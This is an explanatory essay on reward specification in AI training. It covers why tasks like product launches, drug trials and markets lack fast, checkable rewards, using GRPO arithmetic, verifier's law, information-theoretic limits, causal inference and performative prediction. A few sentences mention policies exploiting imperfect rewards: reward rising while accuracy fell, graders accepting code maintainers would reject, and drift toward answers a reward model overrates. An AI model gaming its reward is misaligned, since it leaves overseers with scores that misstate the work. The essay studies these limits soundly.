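# Reward specification where outcomes cannot be checked, and the limits this sets on AI training

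## What a reward function is and why some tasks lack one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a rule called the reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Choosing the reward function is called reward specification. Since late 2024, this kind of training has driven much of AI's progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can calculate the score almost immediately by comparing a final answer with the correct one or by running code. Many other tasks cannot be checked this way. When a company picks a product or a candidate picks a campaign message, for example, nobody can yet compute how well the choice will turn out.

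### The reinforcement learning loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, explains the basic terms using a thermostat. The room is the environment. At each moment the thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives reward for keeping the room near 70°F. Its policy maps what it observes to the probability of each action. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, each of which is one complete attempt, the thermostat learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm, because those actions brought more reward.

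In symbols, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over everything that might happen when the system follows π. No one can calculate this average exactly, so training estimates it from a sample of episodes, and a decent estimate takes many episodes.

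For language models, an episode usually consists of one prompt and one answer, the answer receives a single score, and γ is 1. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write this as a reward of zero for every token (a word or fragment of a word) except the last, which receives the score for the whole answer. The objective then simplifies to E[r(x, y)], the average score of answer y to prompt x.

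Someone has to supply the reward function r, and *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) traces several famous successes to ones that people designed by hand. The design for Go was simple, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Racing was harder. When Sony's researchers rewarded their Gran Turismo agent for progress along the track, it could learn to sit behind a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a crash, so they added a separate reward for overtaking. OpenAI's Dota 2 team combined many signals from the game, using weights chosen by experts. When the team rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower.

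All three teams could watch what went wrong, change the rule and start again, because a game is easy to restart. People had also programmed the game worlds, so a program could read the score directly. Mathewson worries that "we do not program the world", so a system that acts outside games has no score to read.

### How one update works

In an example from Lambert, a prompt asks for a short Python function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three unit tests (small programs that run the code on inputs with known answers) check that the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

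During training the model answers the same prompt several times, say eight. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the answers differ. Imagine that two of the eight programs pass and six fail. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024, scores each answer against the others in its group. *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) gives the formula:

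advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. For each answer, the training procedure takes the change to the model's parameters that would make the answer more likely and multiplies it by the answer's advantage. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. All the guidance comes from differences between scores, so the model gets no information about which line of a failed program was wrong.

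If all eight programs fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model does not change. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact update for right-or-wrong rewards. When k of G answers are correct, the update is the contrast between the correct and incorrect answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is largest when half the answers are correct and zero when all or none are.

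Unanimous groups, in which every attempt gets the same score, are common. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44 per cent for groups of eight. Larger groups help, but hard problems need many attempts. Recovering 95 per cent of the signal that a very large group would give takes 69 attempts on the one-in-twenty problem, compared with 11 on a problem the model solves half the time. *DAPO* (2025) describes a blunter remedy: sampling extra prompts and discarding every group whose answers all score the same. This is practical only where generating and scoring an attempt takes very few resources.

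### Two sources of reward for language models

One source of reward is human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a neural network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its output serves as the reward. Lambert dates the approach to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. The 2022 work produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, a policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. RLHF therefore usually subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

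The other source is a program that checks the answer. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in the 2024 Tülu 3 paper. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, were the method's first successful deployments. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth." "Verifiable" covers more than tasks like sums, which have one right answer to compare against. Thousands of different programs can compute Fibonacci numbers, and a test accepts any of them without anyone having written the solution beforehand.

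The same learning algorithms are used whether the scorer is a program or a learned judge, a contrast Verma (2026) draws in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on one or a few processors. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), an automatic check takes milliseconds of computing and costs a fraction of a cent, which makes millions of attempts affordable, while human raters and large AI graders are slow and expensive. Verifier's law is a rule of thumb that AI masters a task more easily when its solutions are easier to verify.

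A reward that a program can compute may still be the wrong reward. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, an essay on the limits of automated AI research, Reed (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. The tests verify that code behaves correctly on the tested inputs, but it is harder to check whether anyone would want to keep the code, so verifiability is a matter of degree even in programming.

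### Three meanings of "non-verifiable"

A task can be non-verifiable for at least three reasons, and these call for different remedies. Writers on AI often overlook these differences when they sort tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable.

Sometimes people do not agree on what is good. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Readers will differ on which poem is better, and further research will not settle the disagreement. Training can still go ahead, since a reward model will give each poem a score. But the score summarises the tastes of whoever did the rating, and it reduces several qualities to one number. The same raters may also judge differently next month.

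In other cases people agree on the standard, but the result comes late or is hard to observe. A patient either has the disease or does not, but a doctor may need another scan to tell. Everyone accepts the vote count as the measure of an election campaign, but it arrives only after the campaign is over. Better instruments, old records or waiting will often supply the missing fact, though waiting slows training considerably when each update needs thousands of scores.

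Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives these two cases a mathematical form. He asks how much of the uncertainty about the right output a model could resolve from its input, and divides the remainder in two:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

R* is the share of the uncertainty that the input resolves. The term δᵣ covers information that exists and someone could supply, such as a test result or a missing specification, while δᵤ covers questions with no determinate answer, such as which poem is better. More context can reduce δᵣ to zero, but according to Majumdar it cannot reduce δᵤ, regardless of the model's size.

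That division leaves out results that exist only if someone acts, such as how many people will buy a product that nobody has yet offered for sale. After a year on the market, the sales figure will be a definite fact and not a matter of taste, but before the launch it does not exist, so even a better-informed model could not look it up. Reed makes this point about markets, crediting its spirit to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The evidence that a product is good consists of what very many buyers do, and before the launch they have not done it. Collecting more data of the existing kind does not produce the missing figure.

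Reed calls this part of his argument speculative, and it does leave a gap. The purchases do not exist before the launch, but many of the habits, incomes and annoyances that will lead to them do. Someone who knew enough about the buyers might predict the sales fairly well before they happen, and a good prediction could serve as a reward. How accurate such predictions can be in practice is an empirical question.

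### The founder's choice

Suppose a founder can afford one launch and has three ideas: booking software for dentists, a budgeting app for students, and a service that finds spare parts for old farm machinery. She picks one and spends eighteen months building and selling it, and customers either buy it or don't. Her reward is social, meaning it consists of other people's reactions.

Her main difficulty is that results exist only for the product she launches. The other two ideas will never have sales figures, however long she waits. Delay makes this worse, because the figures she does get trickle in over months and also reflect the state of the economy and the quality of her sales staff. Disagreement about standards plays a small part. Investors may argue over whether growth or profit matters more, and some products make money while doing harm, but nobody calls a product that no one buys a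 commercial success.

The group formula works for eight attempts at a Fibonacci function because they start from the same prompt and face the same tests, so their scores are comparable. The founder makes only one attempt, so her reward equals the group mean and her advantage is zero whether she ends up rich or bankrupt. Some training methods instead compare an attempt with a learned estimate of how well such attempts usually go, but that estimate needs data, presumably from many other launches. If she goes back to try the student app afterwards, she will have less money and the market will have changed, so the two results won't be comparable.

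Human founders learn something from a single launch of their own and from other people's launches. The formula describes only one method of training, so although it fails here, a system might still be able to learn the founder's skill in another way.

### Stop, slow, or neither

Does the lack of a computable reward stop AI progress in activities like hers, slow it, or do neither?

Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person must first define a reward function for every new environment. He does not accept that this condition must hold, and proposes learning rewards from human judgements. Reed does not rule out superintelligence, but he expects that even fully automated AI research would not quickly yield systems that excel at everything, because in most fields the necessary signal comes only from laborious use in the economy. David Silver and Richard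 Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, are much less worried. They write, in a passage Byrnes quotes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that agents with rich connections to the world will find "no shortage of grounded signals" to use as reward.

Reed and the two researchers agree on more than their tone suggests. Both sides look to the world, not to a programmer, for the missing reward, but they disagree about how much time and money it takes to get. A sales figure is a grounded signal, but if each one takes eighteen months and a company's savings to obtain, training a system that needs thousands will be slow and expensive. Training takes less time and money if a simulation or an AI grader can stand in for the customers, and less still if skill gained on checkable tasks carries over. Lambert reports that RLVR already improves models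 in domains outside their training, but only in some of them.

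## How speed, noise and repetition make a task easier or harder to train

Feedback can take milliseconds, as with a unit test, or eighteen months, as with a product launch, and many tasks fall in between. The best-known account of why some tasks are easier to train on than others is verifier's law, from AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei notes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku that takes half an hour to solve and a minute to check. He says ease of training is proportional to verifiability. He also makes the bolder prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

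"Proportional" is loose because Wei gives no unit of verifiability, but he breaks the concept into five properties. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Checking a solution takes seconds. A checker can handle many solutions at once. Its results closely track the solutions' real quality, which Wei calls low noise. The check can also rank solutions by quality rather than only pass or fail them.

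All five properties concern the check. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave three conditions that also cover the attempt. The environment has to be resettable, so the system can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt. Resetting is the important addition, because a task can have an excellent check and still allow only one try.

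Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a task needs more than a checkable outcome to be easy to train. Models had learned to operate websites and office software more slowly than they had learned to code, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand identical copies of a code repository, but they cannot all practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Patel calls the missing property grindability, meaning that many attempts can run in parallel against a simulator that always behaves the same way and that engineers can replay. Identical starting points make it possible to work out which action made the difference. Engineers can build clones of Slack or Gmail for practice, but he says this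 takes a great deal of labour for now. He also mentions other possible causes of the lag, such as a shortage of good visual data, so the example supports his idea without proving it.

The table applies these conditions to the Fibonacci program with its three unit tests and to the founder with her one launch.

| Condition | Fibonacci program | Founder's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on what is good | Yes | Mostly, if the aim is commercial success |
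| Fast check | Milliseconds | About eighteen months |
| Many checks at once | Thousands | One |
| Low noise | Good, if the tests are thorough | Poor: the economy and the sales staff also affect sales |
| Ranks solutions | Only if the score counts tests passed | Yes: revenue is a number |
| Resettable | Yes | No: the money has gone and the market has changed |
| Efficient | Millions of attempts | A few in a career |
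| Rewardable | Yes | Yes, but late |
| Grindable | Yes | No |

The program's check is imperfect, because code that contains only the answers 0, 1 and 55 would pass all three tests. The founder's measure, revenue, is more informative in one respect, because it distinguishes a modest success from a huge one.

### How many attempts a small improvement takes

Suppose that one launch in ten succeeds, and that a new way of choosing products would raise this to 12 per cent. That is a gain of a fifth, and any investor would want it. To tell the two success rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the standard approximation for the number of attempts in each group is

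n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12 this becomes

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,840

The comparison therefore needs about 3,840 launches chosen the old way and another 3,840 chosen the new way, or 7,680 in all.

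A checker that takes two seconds per result can check 7,680 results in a little over four hours, or in about sixteen seconds if a thousand copies run in parallel. If each result instead depends on whether a company succeeds or fails over five years, 7,680 results would take 38,400 years one at a time, or about 385 years for an investor who could back a hundred companies at once. Starting all the companies together would cut the wait to five years, but they would then compete for the same customers and staff, which violates the formula's assumption that one attempt does not affect another.

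Halving the gap between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed to detect it. Telling a 20 per cent success rate from a 10 per cent one takes only about 200 attempts per group. Training on slow tasks, which allow few attempts, can therefore still pick up large differences between approaches, but not small ones.

Noise raises the number of attempts needed to tell two success rates apart. If one in ten successes is judged a failure and one in ten failures a success, true success rates of 10 and 12 per cent show up as 18 and 19.6 per cent. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, and each group needs about 9,360 attempts, nearly two and a half times as many as without noise. With a two-second checker, the extra attempts take at most a few more hours of computing, but when each attempt is a company, there is no practical way to run them.

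Reinforcement learning adjusts the model a little after every batch without first running a significance test, and the errors partly cancel over many batches. The calculation still gives a fair idea of the scale, because any method needs more attempts to average out luck when the improvement is small relative to the noise. The calculation also assumes that the learner sees only success or failure.

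### How much information a result carries

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a related argument about information in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in October of that year. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

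H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent, and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent, where failure is almost always the expected result. The length of the episode makes no difference, so a month of work graded only as a pass or a fail yields no more information than a one-line answer with the same success rate.

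Ord compares this with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model is trained to predict the next token of existing text and is corrected at every token. He estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early in pretraining and about 3 bits towards the end. A reasoning episode of 10,000 tokens provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, and he guesses that tasks which take a person an hour and a half may run to a million tokens. He estimates that the information gained per hour of training falls by a factor of between a thousand and a million. For projects that last a month, he quotes the technologist Steve Newman, who calls a single bit each month "a slow way to make progress." If one launch in ten succeeds, the outcome of the founder's launch provides less than half a bit after eighteen months.

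These figures are upper limits, as Ord says, so a model may learn less. Partial credit would raise the limits. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether an attempt worked nearly always helps, while knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment rarely does. Ord guessed that the shortage of information would lead models to become very good at the tasks they trained on but pick up fewer unplanned skills.

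An experiment in *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, is consistent with this arithmetic. Researchers froze a language model's original parameters and trained only a small add-on, a technique called low-rank adaptation. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with the smallest possible add-on did as well as reinforcement learning on the whole model. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its roughly 320,000 verdicts provided at most 320,000 bits. The add-on had about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store them. The result suggests that reinforcement learning conveys little information, but also that a few hundred thousand bits can noticeably improve a model's mathematics.

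*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay from July, offers an explanation, which its author calls speculative, for how reinforcement learning can achieve so much with so little information. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred or a few thousand updates. On this account, it works because all the information in a verdict concerns the task, while most of the information in pretraining goes toward predicting words unrelated to it. The essay's best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts, even though imitation gives the model feedback on every token. Patel, who had earlier made an argument much like Ord's, now thinks that small, targeted updates may be an advantage because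 they leave the model's other knowledge alone.

The essay does not dispute Ord's count of bits. It adds that reinforcement learning succeeds only because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch. Reinforcement learning also improves a model mainly on tasks similar to the rewarded one, much as Ord expected.

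This answer works well for mathematics and code but applies less fully to the founder's case. The essay assumes in a footnote that the reward measures exactly what the trainer wants. Her sales figure is a much noisier measure, so even the half a bit it provides partly reflects luck. But the one-bit ceiling applies only to the final result. Over eighteen months she also hears complaints, loses customers to rivals and learns which prices people refuse to pay. A method that scores only the final result uses none of this information, which is one reason Patel wants models to learn on the job.

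### A drug trial with a clear standard and a slow check

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's biological target and generative AI to design the molecule. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes an application for approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

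The trial meets most of the conditions of verifier's law, but it is slow. There is wide agreement on what would count as success. The 320 patients receive either the drug or a placebo at random, and neither they nor their doctors know which, so the trial avoids much of the noise that spoils the founder's figures. Each patient takes part for 52 weeks, but the company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and to have first results in December 2029, more than three years after the first dose (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Finding enough suitable patients, at about 50 hospitals and clinics, takes more of that time than the treatment does, and faster computers won't speed up recruitment.

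AI has sped up the work that comes before the trials. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told Proffitt that the company's records for getting from nothing to a drug candidate are 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic." The company identified the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030. By his figures, finding the candidate in an afternoon would have saved at most a year and a half out of nearly eleven years.

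An earlier measurement can sometimes stand in for the final one. In July Insilico Medicine (2026) summarised its Phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on 60 milligrams once a day could force an average of 98.4 millilitres more air out of their lungs than at the start, while those on placebo could force out 20.3 millilitres less. These results arrive much sooner than the final one, and they carry more than one bit because they record how much each patient improved or declined. A system could train on them if a gain at 12 weeks reliably predicted benefit after a year, but nobody yet knows whether it does, which is partly why the company is running the longer trial.

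### Preparation can make a task checkable

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand. Finding mistakes in someone else's code by reading it is tedious, but once somebody has written a thorough set of tests, a computer can check any number of programs against them. Similarly, checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem is trivial with an answer key.

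The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* describes the answer key as privileged information, which the checker has during training but the model lacks when it later meets a new problem. Without the key, checking a final answer given without any working is almost as hard as solving the problem. Competition mathematics became convenient for training partly because people had already solved the problems and written down the answers.

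So a task that looks uncheckable may become checkable once someone pays for the tests. This makes the law less useful for forecasting, since it doesn't predict which tasks people will choose to prepare. Preparation also works only when someone can find the answer in advance, which nobody can do for the sales of the founder's unlaunched product.

Checking a task can take as long as doing it, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in five words, such as Wei's example "Eat only bison and broccoli", but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

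The person who does the work can sometimes make it easier to check by supplying more than the answer. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but someone who sees only the product may need an impossibly long time to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Supplying the two primes makes the check quick. Proofs and lists of sources help in the same way. However, *Rethinking Verifiability* notes that such extras save the checker work without adding any fact about whether the answer is right. For example, a careful business plan helps an investor spot a mistake in the reasoning, but customers may still not want the product.

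Wei's main evidence for the law is that most proposed AI benchmarks were easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also observes that benchmarks without the first four of his properties have difficulty becoming popular. This weakens the evidence, because the record then contains too few hard-to-check tasks to show how much worse AI does on them. Karpathy draws a milder conclusion in a 2026 talk that *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises. He thinks AI can eventually automate everything, and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

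### Human experts also need good feedback

People have the same difficulty. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is missing or biased. The teacher's essay *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes his examples. A meteorologist works in a kind environment and soon finds out whether a forecast was right. An emergency-room doctor, who also knows a great deal but has to decide quickly, works in a wicked one.

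Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable enough and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Kahneman had spent decades documenting the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on their work, gives the stock market as an example of an environment that is not predictable enough, and chess and poker as examples of environments that are.

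Poker involves a lot of luck, so a player can bet correctly and lose, but someone who plays thousands of hands can still learn which bets make money over time. A founder, by contrast, might launch three companies in her life. From their outcomes alone, she could hardly tell a good method from a lucky one, however confident she felt.

If founders have had little chance to learn from results, a model that has read widely about business might match many of them without training on the results of any launches. It would not need feedback as accurate as the score a Go program gets at the end of every game. If the market is too unpredictable, more practice would not help a person or a model much.

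Human founders probably do learn something from three launches, though, because people learn a lot from a little experience. Patel estimates that today's models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as humans during training. He gives no calculation, and the figure is surely rough. But even if it is wrong by a factor of a thousand, feedback that is barely enough to teach a person would be far too little for current training methods.

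## Why some rewards can only be found out by acting

Companies and public offices hold records of many past product launches, advertising campaigns and elections. If a model could predict from these records how well a new product would sell, it could score the founder's three ideas without launching any of them, and it would matter less that real launches are slow and rare. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have argued from different premises that records may not be enough, though none of their arguments rules out a good guess.

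### Rewards that come from other people

A unit test gives the same result for the same program every time. The founder's reward, like votes, trust and prestige, is social. It depends on people who know things she doesn't and who can change their minds or leave.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated what happens to a learner when its caregiver leaves. The learner moves around a five-by-five grid, losing 0.045 in reward for each step forward and receiving 0.4 from the caregiver for reaching a green square. It becomes good at reaching the square while the caregiver is there, but when the caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, its performance soon drops to zero, because each step forward still reduces its reward and it no longer gets any for reaching the square.

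### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Even if everyone stayed and answered every question, collecting what they know would be difficult. Hayek (1945) made this argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. A planner would need to know what resources exist and what people want, but that knowledge "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". Each person has a small part of it, and the parts often conflict. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are sailing half empty this week. Statistics lose this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. The founder might need to know that one repairer hoards old gearboxes and that the nearest dealer never answers the phone at harvest time.

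Prices let people act on facts they don't know. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and buyers use less of it, without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. But a price forms only where people trade, and nobody has traded the founder's product yet.

This part of the argument depends on how hard knowledge is to gather. Hayek grants that it is "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the market's answer. A system that talks with millions of people could gather far more information than a statistical office could in 1945.

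Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, which appeared in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002). He describes competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, including which things are goods and how much they are worth. Much of what people know is an ability to spot opportunities, which they cannot list for an official and can use only once they learn from the market what others want. A farmer may not know what he would pay for a gearbox delivered the next morning until somebody offers him one. If so, a complete collection of what everyone knows today would not include the amount he would pay.

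Hayek also limits his argument. He had written in 1945 that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge available, so the argument applies less to science than to trade. In the lecture he adds that nobody can test the theory of competition in the cases that matter, because nobody knows which facts a perfect procedure would have found. We can only test whether societies that use competition discover more than others, and he thinks history shows that they do. That is some evidence for markets over central planning, but it doesn't measure how well a forecaster could guess the sales of one product.

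### Observing and intervening

Records of past choices can mislead someone making a new choice, even when every entry is correct. Suppose the founder finds records of 100 farm spare-parts services and 100 dental booking products. 42 of the parts services and 18 of the dental products succeeded, so parts look more than twice as promising. But people with years of experience in the trade started 80 of the parts services and only 20 of the dental products. Experienced founders succeeded half the time with either product and newcomers one time in ten, so the choice of product made no difference.

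Statisticians write the share of successes among people who chose parts as P(success | parts), which here is 0.42. The share that would succeed if someone assigned founders to parts regardless of their experience is P(success | do(parts)). Half of the 200 founders were experienced, so this is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, and the figure for dental software is the same. A reinforcement learning system needs the second quantity, so *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats expected reward as the effect of an intervention. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the "do" notation, gives the example of a founder's question, "What will happen if we double the price?", which observational data alone cannot answer.

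Pearl arranges questions in three layers: seeing (what do the records show?), doing (what happens if I act?) and imagining (what would have happened if I had acted differently?). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) represents the world as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from other variables and from hidden background factors. It proves that, for almost every such set, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layer above unanswered, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. The exceptions are so rare that a set drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because for any set of mechanisms, another set produces exactly the same records but different effects of acting.

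The table adapts one of their examples, about a medical treatment, to free trials of a product. The four types of product are equally common.

| Type of product | Founder offers a free trial | Result in the records | Result if every founder had to offer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wants it | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Sells only with a trial | No | Fails | Succeeds |
| Sells either way | No | Succeeds | Succeeds |
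| Sells either way | Yes | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the records, half the products with a trial succeed, and so do half of those without one. We would see the same records in the world described by the table, where requiring a trial would raise the success rate to three quarters, and in a world where trials have no effect on anyone and requiring one would leave the rate at one half. More records of the same kind would not show which world we are in.

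The records can even make a treatment look helpful when it does harm on average. In another of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who took a drug than among those who didn't. Yet only 25 per cent would survive if everyone took the drug, against 40 per cent if nobody did. The gap in the records arose because the doctors had been good at choosing the patients whom the drug would help.

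The theorem applies to records taken alone, and its authors deny that it makes causal inference impossible in general. Bareinboim (2025) explains that whether someone can work out an effect depends on the question, the data and the assumptions together. In the example of dental software and farm parts, if experience is the only thing that affects both the choice of product and its success, then comparing experienced founders with each other, and newcomers with each other, gives the right answer. But the records cannot show that experience is the only such factor. The founders who chose farm parts may also have been richer, for example, without anyone recording it.

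A natural experiment needs a weaker assumption because the treatment is assigned at random. If a ministry gave grants for parts services by lottery, winners and losers would differ on average only by luck, so a gap in their later success would show the grant's effect. Internet companies get the same benefit by showing different versions of a page to random groups of users, though they have to act to do this, not just read records. Neither method directly measures demand for a product that nobody has offered. Applying the results to such a product requires the further assumption that the new buyers resemble the old ones.

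After a failed launch, the founder may wonder whether the student app would have sold. That question belongs to the imagining layer, and even experiments generally cannot answer it, because she cannot live through the same eighteen months again. A model working on a resettable task, such as programming, can return to nearly the same starting point and try a different choice.

### Predictions that change the result

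A bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on it. The performative risk is the model's average loss (a measure of its error) on the data that it brings about:

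PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

Ordinary machine learning minimises loss on a fixed dataset. Here each change to θ also changes the data, usually in a way the person choosing θ does not know in advance.

Suppose the founder forecasts monthly orders, in hundreds, and hires sales staff to match. More staff bring in more orders, so a forecast of θ leads to 10 + 0.5θ orders on average. She starts with a forecast of 0 and gets 10. She refits the forecast to 10, and orders rise to 15. Her next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They approach 20, where the forecast matches the result because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because refitting no longer changes the model.

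Refitting does not always settle down. They prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data shift when θ changes by one unit. The number γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as θ or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1, and in the founder's case it is 0.5. If each extra unit of forecast brought in 1.2 extra units of orders, her forecasts would run 0, 10, 22, 36.4 and keep growing. Forecasts can also alternate for ever. If drivers crowd onto a road whenever an app predicts that it will be clear, and avoid it whenever the app predicts a jam, every forecast is wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that there may be no stable point when the response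 jumps.

Suppose the founder had kept her forecast, θ, at 10 for years. She would know very precisely that this forecast brings 15 units of orders, but not how orders depend on the forecast. They could be 10 + 0.5θ, 5 + θ, or 15 whatever she forecasts. To learn that the slope is 0.5, she has to change the forecast. Two settings are enough if she knows that the response is a straight line, but a curved response takes more. In the straight-line case, raising the forecast by 10 raises orders by 5, which gives the slope of 0.5.

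A stable forecast may also be bad for business. If each unit of orders earns 1 and each unit of forecast costs 0.6 in wages, her profit is 10 + 0.5θ − 0.6θ, or 10 − 0.1θ. She earns 8 at the stable forecast of 20, but would earn 10 with a forecast of 0 and no extra staff. She would never learn this by refitting, because she refits only for accuracy.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one. In a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues, a prediction further from 50% makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. With a natural bias of 0.2 and a sensitivity of 0.2, their formulas give a stable setting of 0.25, but the setting with the lowest performative risk is about 0.33. They also prove that the stable and lowest-risk settings are close when predictions affect outcomes only weakly and the loss is well behaved.

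The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails when a market changes for other reasons. The simulation used real credit records but an invented rule for how applicants respond, so it doesn't show how large ε is in practice. For many forecasts, ε is probably close to zero because hardly anyone acts on them.

### Rewards that exist but stay hidden

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, the system sees its reward after every action. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, drops this assumption in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. Her first example is a woman in Dominica who gives money to a malaria charity. The donation may save a life in Africa, but she will probably never see the result.

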